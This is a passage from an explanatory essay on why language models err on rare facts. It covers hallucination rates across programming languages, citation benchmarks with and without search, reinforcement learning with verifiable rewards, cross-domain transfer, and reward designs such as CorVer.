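Comparing common and rare facts within a single field avoids many of these difficulties. Within mental health, GPT-4o invented more references on less-studied disorders than on depression. Fan and colleagues' programming results allow a similar comparison within computing.

Researchers asked models to write code in Python, which dominates public code, and in R, Scala and Elixir, which programmers use much less. A reply counted as a hallucination if it tried to install software, import code or call a function that doesn't exist. Programs have to use exact names, many of which are arbitrary. For example, the Python library pandas has no function called read_jsonl. It reads JSONL files with read_json and an extra setting, which a programmer who didn't know this would have to look up.

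| Replies with a hallucination | Python | R | Scala | Elixir |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Chat | 48.7% | 60.0% | 80.0% | 82.7% |
| GPT-5 | 28.7% | 47.3% | 63.3% | 62.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 21.3% | 21.3% | 42.0% | 42.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 20.0% | 30.0% | 29.3% | 23.3% |
| GPT-5.2 (thinking) | 30.0% | 29.3% | 34.0% | 35.0% |

GPT-5 made errors more than twice as often in Scala and Elixir as in Python. The task and the discipline were the same, so the rarity of Scala and Elixir is the obvious explanation, although the languages also organise their libraries differently. The differences in error rate were much smaller for Claude Opus 4.5 and for GPT-5.2 with reasoning. If each language had about 150 replies, Claude's 3.3-point difference between Python and Elixir could easily be due to chance. The best models of late 2025 had apparently learned enough of the less common languages to close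 most of the gap.

A gap of more than 30 points between Python and Scala in one model is as large as many of the gaps between disciplines in earlier sections. A test that drew its computing questions from Scala and its history questions from the lives of famous rulers could therefore reverse a ranking of the two subjects. Fan and colleagues found the same effect at a finer scale, with models making far more mistakes about content than about titles. Web pages often repeat the names of functions and the titles of papers, but the details of what a function does or what a paper reports may appear only in the full source.

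### What search can supply

If a model lacks a fact because few documents contain it, the simplest remedy is to give it one of those documents. Kandpal and colleagues tested this by giving GPT-Neo models a 300-word Wikipedia passage containing the answer to each question in the Natural Questions dataset. Accuracy rose dramatically, most of all on rare facts. The models then did best on questions with few relevant documents, the reverse of the usual pattern. People who read the passages also did best on these questions, perhaps because Wikipedia's articles on obscure subjects are shorter and the questions about them simpler.

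In practice, a system has to find the passage first. Kandpal and colleagues tried BM25, a standard search method that ranks passages by the words they share with the question, and gave the models its top three results. Accuracy improved at every level of frequency, and rare facts again benefited most. But BM25 was slightly less likely to find the right passage when the fact was rare, so accuracy still depended somewhat on frequency.

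Language models with web search now do very well on short questions whose answers are well documented. Fan and colleagues report that GPT-5 with reasoning and search answers 95.1% of SimpleQA questions correctly. About 3% of the official answers are thought to be wrong, so this is close to the highest possible score. Without search, GPT-5 got 49% in Kalai and colleagues' test.

The main part of HalluHard is harder. It has 950 opening questions on legal cases, medical guidelines, research and coding, and a second model asks two follow-up questions in each conversation. The tested model must cite a source for its factual claims. An automated judge finds the source, reads the full text where it can, and checks whether the source exists as cited and supports the claim. The figures below, from February 2026, are the share of checked claims that failed or, for coding, the share of whole replies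 that failed.

| Failed | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.5, with search | GPT-5.2 (thinking) | GPT-5.2 (thinking), with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal cases | 46.0% | 44.8% | 33.0% | 33.5% | 35.6% |
| Research | 84.1% | 84.0% | 29.6% | 75.3% | 52.6% |
| Medical guidelines | 85.9% | 85.6% | 29.2% | 74.0% | 48.8% |
| Coding | 31.7% | 25.7% | 29.0% | 32.2% | 15.8% |
| Average | 61.9% | 60.0% | 30.2% | 53.8% | 38.2% |

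The judge rejects a claim if the source supports only part of it or if the citation gives the wrong year, so a true statement with a faulty reference counts as a hallucination. The judge can also make mistakes. On about 120 claims from the research questions, it agreed with two human annotators 87.9% of the time on whether the source supported the claim, while the annotators agreed with each other 92.5% of the time. The table is therefore better for comparing models with and without search than for estimating how often they mislead people.

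Search halved Claude Opus 4.5's average error rate, but it made no clear difference to Claude's coding or to GPT-5.2's legal answers. In the research questions, search reduced errors in references much more than errors in what models said about those references.

| Research questions | Reference wrong | Content unsupported |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.6% | 83.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, with search | 7.0% | 29.5% |
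| GPT-5.2 (thinking) | 28.1% | 73.8% |
| GPT-5.2 (thinking), with search | 6.4% | 51.6% |

Fan and colleagues attribute much of the remaining problem to PDFs. Many research papers are available mainly in that format, and the models couldn't open the PDFs that their searches found. So a model could confirm a paper's title and authors from a web page and then describe its contents from memory. Errors could also persist through a conversation, with about 4% to 20% of the incorrect references in the first reply to a research question reappearing in later replies, depending on the model.

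HalluHard still favours search, because its research papers and medical guidelines are all online. Much of the material on rare facts in the humanities is not online. A search engine can't find a land dispute in an archive that nobody has scanned, and a monograph may appear online only as a title and a short description. On the Chinese imperial examinations, passages from Wikipedia often made models' answers worse, while historians who could consult their own sources doubled their scores. Sun and colleagues propose storing rarer facts in knowledge graphs, which record each fact as a subject, a relation and an object, but they note that these graphs also have little information on obscure subjects.

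Even when the right page is online, a model has to search for it. A model that confidently attributes *Choke* to Chuck Palahniuk may not search at all, and a search for the title alone will mostly return his novel. The date 1996 is the clue that the question is about a different book, but the barn question has no such clue. A search for the author of the barn example will mostly return pages that name Goldman, so he will appear to be the right answer. Someone who already suspects that Goldman took the example from another philosopher can search for that and find Ginet's name in the Stanford Encyclopedia or in a footnote.

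## Experiments on training: why mathematics and science moved ahead

Search can supply facts that a model lacks, but it cannot find a proof that nobody has written. Much of the recent progress in mathematics came from training in which models practised on many problems and a program marked their answers.

### Practice that a program can mark

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards starts with a problem whose answer a program can check, such as the area under a curve. The model attempts the problem many times, each time writing out its working and then an answer. The program checks each answer, and an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to make the successful attempts more likely and the failed ones less likely. The process then repeats with new problems.

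If people marked the attempts instead, a model would get only as many attempts as its developer could pay them to mark. With a program, the limit is computing power. The AI policy researcher Helen Toner, in *2 big questions for AI progress in 2025-2026*, gives this as the main reason developers have concentrated on mathematics and coding.

Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, describe one such set-up in detail. At each step, their models made 16 attempts at each of 512 problems. An attempt earned 1 if it was right and 0 if it was wrong. The algorithm then compared each attempt with the others at the same problem:

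advantage = (reward − group's mean reward) / group's standard deviation

If 4 of the 16 attempts are right, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43. Each right attempt has an advantage of about +1.7 and becomes more likely, while each wrong one has about −0.6 and becomes less likely. If all 16 fail, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing. So the method works only on problems that the model sometimes solves.

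Mathematics and code suit it well. For a calculation, a checking program picks out the final answer and compares it with the key, using algebra software to recognise equivalent forms. For code, the checking program runs the model's code on test cases. For a proof in a formal language, a proof checker verifies every step.

Proof checkers can also verify proofs that are far too long for people to read. On 20 November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He produced it with the help of Anthropic's Claude (Faisal, *Mathematicians Certify Claude's Riemann Hypothesis Proof*, 2026). The proof is 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the Lean and Mathlib communities, reports that within a day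 dozens of people had compiled the code, two tools had confirmed that it proves the right statement, and several independent checkers had accepted the proof.

No program can mark an essay on a minor poet in this way, because it can't tell whether a reading of a poem is sound. Andrej Karpathy's *Verifiability* lists three conditions for this kind of practice: the model can start afresh, it can make many attempts efficiently, and an automatic process can reward each one. The essay doesn't meet the last condition. Toner adds that a definite answer isn't always easy to check. Whether a certain reaction will produce a certain chemical has a definite answer, but finding it takes a laboratory.

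The poet's birthday meets all three of Karpathy's conditions, yet practice would hardly help. A model that has never stored the date has to guess among 365 days, and 16 different random guesses would include the right one only about 4% of the time. A right-or-wrong mark carries at most one bit of information, while picking one day out of 365 takes about 8.5 bits. The model learns only one birthday from a lucky guess, whereas it can learn a method that works on other integrals from solving one. Verifiable rewards should therefore improve a model's accuracy on derivable answers much more than on arbitrary facts, in every discipline.

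### Does practice in mathematics help elsewhere?

Practice in mathematics could still help in the humanities if it improved reasoning in general, because historians also reason. *Breaking Barriers* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) compared 18 open models before and after reinforcement learning. The 16 tests covered mathematics, coding and "knowledge-intensive reasoning", a category that covered medicine, law, finance and checking claims against tables.

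On average, accuracy rose by 2.87 percentage points in the fields a model had trained on and fell by 3.19 points in other fields. Models trained on mathematics, code or both gained 11.08 points in mathematics and 5.82 in coding but lost 0.27 in knowledge-intensive reasoning.

Individual models varied widely around these averages. Three models lost more than 23 points each outside their training fields. Without them, the average change outside the training fields would be a gain of 1.3 points, although nine of the other fifteen models still lost accuracy. Some scores also seem to depend on the form of the answer. One model's score on PubMedQA, a medical test with the answers "yes", "no" and "maybe", fell from 3.26% to 1.28% after training in finance. Random guessing would score about 33%, so the model probably often failed to give its answer in the expected form.

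The 18 models differed in many ways besides their training fields, so Hu and colleagues also ran a controlled experiment. They trained three copies of a model with 1.5 billion parameters, each on 40,000 problems from one of the three areas. The copy trained on mathematics gained 3.13 points in mathematics and lost 1.81 elsewhere. The copy trained on knowledge-intensive questions improved in mathematics but got worse at knowledge-intensive questions. Adding questions from history or law to the training may therefore not be enough to improve a model in those fields. A different model, with 3 billion parameters, gained 1.41 points outside mathematics after the researchers trained it on mathematics, so such training doesn't always cause losses elsewhere.

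Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) found in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* that whether gains in mathematics carry over to other fields depends on the training method. They tested over 20 open reasoning models, and most of those that did well in mathematics had not improved much in other fields. Models trained with reinforcement learning carried over more of their gains than those trained by supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates worked solutions. The researchers then trained the same base model both ways on the same mathematics problems.

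| Qwen3-14B, score in % | Before | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, average of four tests | 27.7 | 49.8 | 53.8 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | 42.6 | 55.9 | 57.7 |
| Healthcare exam questions (HeadQA) | 37.6 | 34.8 | 40.2 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 69.2 | 42.3 | 70.0 |
| Recognising hallucinations (HaluEval) | 35.7 | 2.3 | 40.7 |

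Imitation improved mathematics almost as much as reinforcement learning did, but it damaged other abilities. On a test request for a resignation email, imitation changed how the model ranked 158 of the tokens in its reply, including many instances of "Wait", while reinforcement learning changed only 14. The 2026 version of *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* attributes the difference to whether a model learns from its own attempts or from another model's text. Supervised training on a model's own attempts also transfers well.

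The table probably exaggerates how far reasoning itself carries over. HaluEval asks for yes-or-no judgements, so a model that scores 2.3% has probably stopped answering in the expected form. The starting model also had trouble answering clearly. It scored only 10.0% on CoQA, a test of simple questions about a passage, and reinforcement learning raised this to 28.2%. Any training that teaches a base model to answer clearly will raise its scores in many fields. Hu and colleagues excluded pure base models for this reason, which may explain why they found less transfer.

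*To Mix or To Merge* (2026) provides better evidence of spillover, at least into science. The researchers first taught a 4-billion-parameter base model to answer questions, using 14 million examples. Reinforcement learning on mathematics then raised its score on GPQA Diamond from 42.68% to 58.46%. Training on science itself raised it only to 53.79%. The test has 198 questions, so the difference between the two kinds of training could be due to chance, but the gain of nearly 16 points from mathematics is too large for that.

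The researchers suggest that the science tests depend more on logic and calculation than on scientific knowledge. If so, science moved ahead with mathematics because a model can work out the answers to many science exam questions. The mathematics training barely changed the model's score for using software tools, which went from 50.05% to 50.32%.

Cheng and colleagues compared six fields, training models on 3,000 problems from each. Models improved at mathematics, coding and science when the training problems came from another field. They improved at logic puzzles, predicting a program's output and reading tables mainly when they practised on those tasks. Cheng and colleagues suggest that pretraining contains much more mathematics, code and science, so reinforcement learning in any field can draw out abilities the model already has. MBZUAI, the Abu Dhabi university where several of the researchers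 work, describes reasoning as a collection of skills specific to particular fields in *What reinforcement learning can teach language models about reasoning* (2025).

None of the six fields is in the humanities. History could fit either pattern, because pretraining text contains a lot of history but probably few historical arguments that end in a checkable answer.

Training on harder mathematics can also lower a model's performance on other tasks. When Cheng and colleagues trained a model on mostly difficult mathematics problems instead of a mixture, its score on a competition exam rose from 15.8% to 21.7%, but its score on a simple coding test fell from 82.3% to 73.1%.

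### Reasoning training and factual errors

These transfer experiments provide little evidence about rare facts, and Hu and colleagues removed fact-recall questions from their training data. Concern about factual errors grew in April 2025, when OpenAI released the reasoning models o3 and o4-mini and reported that both made more false claims about people than the older o1. But GPT-5-mini, a reasoning model that OpenAI released a few months later, gave far fewer wrong answers on SimpleQA than o4-mini, so reasoning training doesn't inevitably cause a high error rate.

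Early studies disagreed about how general the problem was. *Reasoning Models Hallucinate More* (2025) tested twelve models on three benchmarks and found significantly more hallucinations after large-scale reinforcement learning or training on long worked solutions. The most common error was a mistake in the reasoning that led to a wrong answer. The second most common was a wrong final answer after correct reasoning.

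*Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?* (2025) found more factual errors, particularly in models trained with only imitation or only reinforcement learning, and recommends combining the two. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), a survey, still treats it as an open question whether models trained with both make more factual errors. It also cites the evidence that reinforcement learning makes models abstain less.

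Later experiments help separate the effect of this training from the effect of letting a finished model think before it answers. Thinking often improves recall, especially of rare facts. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026), thinking raised Gemini 3 Pro's recall of rare facts by 20.1 percentage points and of popular facts by 11.3. Models trained to think recovered 40% to 65% of the facts they had stored but couldn't recall directly, but only about 5% to 15% of the facts they hadn't stored. A model that has stored Ginet's connection with the barns might therefore recall it after writing a few lines about epistemology, but more thinking will rarely help a model that never stored it.

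In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) found that when a model using this method of recall invents a fact in its reasoning, its final answer is more likely to be false. Choosing lines of reasoning without invented facts improved accuracy.

Training on mathematics doesn't seem to make models good at retrieving the facts they have stored. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) found that telling gpt-oss-20b to think step by step raised its recall by 1.1 percentage points on TriviaQA and 1.3 on Natural Questions. The same instruction didn't help with mathematics, presumably because models already reason step by step on mathematics problems. Reinforcement learning on factual questions improved models' recall of stored facts.

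But rewards for factual answers can also teach a model falsehoods. Suppose a model asked for a poet's birthplace writes that she studied in Lyon, takes that back, and then correctly answers "Geneva". A program that checks only the final answer rewards the whole attempt, so the false statement about Lyon becomes more likely too. A user might well ask where the poet studied, whereas an abandoned line of working in mathematics does little harm because nobody will later ask the model for it.

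Atmakuru (2026), in *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training*, found that models memorised even false claims that they had immediately retracted, and that the effect was strongest on the hardest training questions. Rewarding a hallucination made a model less likely to abstain from it later, by 7.23% on average. If the hardest questions tend to concern the rarest facts, this kind of training would do the most damage to accuracy on those facts.

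A possible remedy is to reward thinking only when it improves on a direct answer. *Mitigating Factual Hallucination in Large Reasoning Models via Mixed-Mode Advantage Regularization* (2026) describes a training method that compares a model's attempts with and without thinking. The method improved factual reliability on several tests and preserved the model's mathematical ability.

Reasoning training can thus raise both accuracy and the hallucination rate, because it helps a model retrieve stored facts and discourages it from abstaining. Claude Fable 5.1's scores on AA-Omniscience fit this pattern when compared with Claude 4.1 Opus's, but Gemini 4 Carbon's low hallucination rate doesn't. Outsiders don't know how the companies trained these models, so they can't tell how much of either result comes from reasoning training.

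### Rewards beyond mathematics

Many correct answers outside mathematics and coding don't match the answer key word for word, so developers often use another language model to grade them. Cheng and colleagues used a small model to grade science answers. Because its grades were less reliable, they kept only questions that a strong model solved much more often than a weak one. This and earlier filtering reduced the science questions from about 232,000 to 3,600, while about 54,000 of 162,000 mathematics problems remained.

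Toner points out that a judge model can assess almost anything, but its marks aren't guaranteed to match the truth or an expert's judgement. She adds that judging is often easier than producing; for example, someone who can't design a logo can recognise a good one. That advantage may help with the structure of an essay but not with an obscure date, because a judge model that lacks the date can't recognise it.

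*Beyond Math and Code* (Fan, Hao and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar point about factual questions. A judge may have learned from much the same text as the model it marks, so the two can have the same gaps. Both might accept "Goldman" as the source of the fake-barn case, for example. Judges are also slow. Marking each sentence separately takes 24,000 judgements in a small training run of 100 updates, with 3 questions per update, 16 answers per question and 5 sentences per answer.

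Their alternative, CorVer, scores each sentence using word counts. A small program finds the sentence's subject and object, and a search index counts how often their words occur close together in Wikipedia. The sentence loses 0.2 points for a count of zero, loses 0.1 for 1 to 4, earns nothing for 5 to 19, and gains 0.1 for 20 or more. The model also receives a separate reward for a correct final answer. In a check of 700 sentences, 24% of those with a count of zero were correct, compared with 81% of those with a count of at least 20.

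Fan, Hao and colleagues trained six models with CorVer, and all six improved on all five factual tests. The reward for correct answers also contributed, so the counts don't explain all of the improvement.

| Test | Average gain in accuracy, percentage points |
|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 9.59 |
| Natural Questions | 9.44 |
| PopQA | 8.06 |
| TriviaQA | 7.81 |
| SimpleQA | 2.29 |

The gain was smallest on SimpleQA, where small models have stored very few of the answers. This is consistent with the training mainly helping a model use facts it has already stored.

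CorVer is weak on rare facts because it penalises a sentence for being unusual even when it is true. A sentence that correctly credits Ginet with the fake-barn example could well receive a lower reward than one that credits Goldman. The reward for a correct final answer can offset this, but only when the rare fact is the answer to the question.

CorVer also penalises "I don't know" as heavily as a wrong answer, so higher accuracy doesn't show that a model makes fewer false statements. In the same comparison, KnowRL, which trains a model to abstain when a question is beyond its knowledge, lowered Qwen3-4B's average accuracy from 28.6% to 20.8%. Longer training increased refusals without improving accuracy. Refusals earned no credit, so these scores don't show whether KnowRL made the model more trustworthy.

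Detailed marking lists like those in ProHist-Bench could serve as rewards for training models in historical reasoning, but this would require far more questions than historians wrote for that test.

### Will the gap last?

Karpathy expects models to improve quickly at tasks that a program can check, possibly surpassing the best human experts, and to lag at many others. Progress on the rest would depend on weaker methods such as imitation, or on abilities happening to carry over from other tasks. The Decoder's *LLMs crush coding and math but choke on casual questions* reports that he made much the same argument in 2026. It also mentions rumours from 2025 that OpenAI had a "universal verifier" that would extend reinforcement learning to every field, but nothing concrete had come out by the time of the article.

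In 2025, Toner was more optimistic about spillover. Her best guess was that developers would find automatic checks for some more fields, though only for a small share of what people want from AI, and that models would then need only small, hand-made sets of examples to do very well in many other fields. She observes that reasoning models seem to have learned general habits from mathematics and coding, such as noticing mistakes, backtracking, and dividing problems into parts. A historian who dates a letter from a reference to Elizabeth I's death uses some of the same habits.

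Results since then support part of each view. The gain of nearly 16 points on GPQA Diamond shows that training in mathematics can improve performance in science. ChatGPT also outscored the best successful applicant on the University of Tokyo's humanities track in 2026, so models have improved outside STEM too. But its lead was smaller than on the science track, and Hu and colleagues found that training in mathematics and coding brought almost no benefit in law, medicine and finance. Their experiments used much smaller models than ChatGPT, and larger models may carry more of the benefit over to other fields. In their comparisons, however, gains within the training fields grew faster with model size than gains outside them.

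Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, describe a "growing chasm" between performance on verifiable and open-ended tasks. They cite an experiment in which leading AI agents wrote research papers and expert reviewers rejected them. The papers were about AI, so this example of the gap is within computing. An open-ended research project in computing may be harder for a model than a well-defined question in history.

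The outcome of this disagreement matters less for rare facts. If Toner is right, a few hundred expertly marked essays might teach a model to weigh the claims in a land dispute as a historian would, but they wouldn't teach it when the dispute took place unless one of the essays gave the date.
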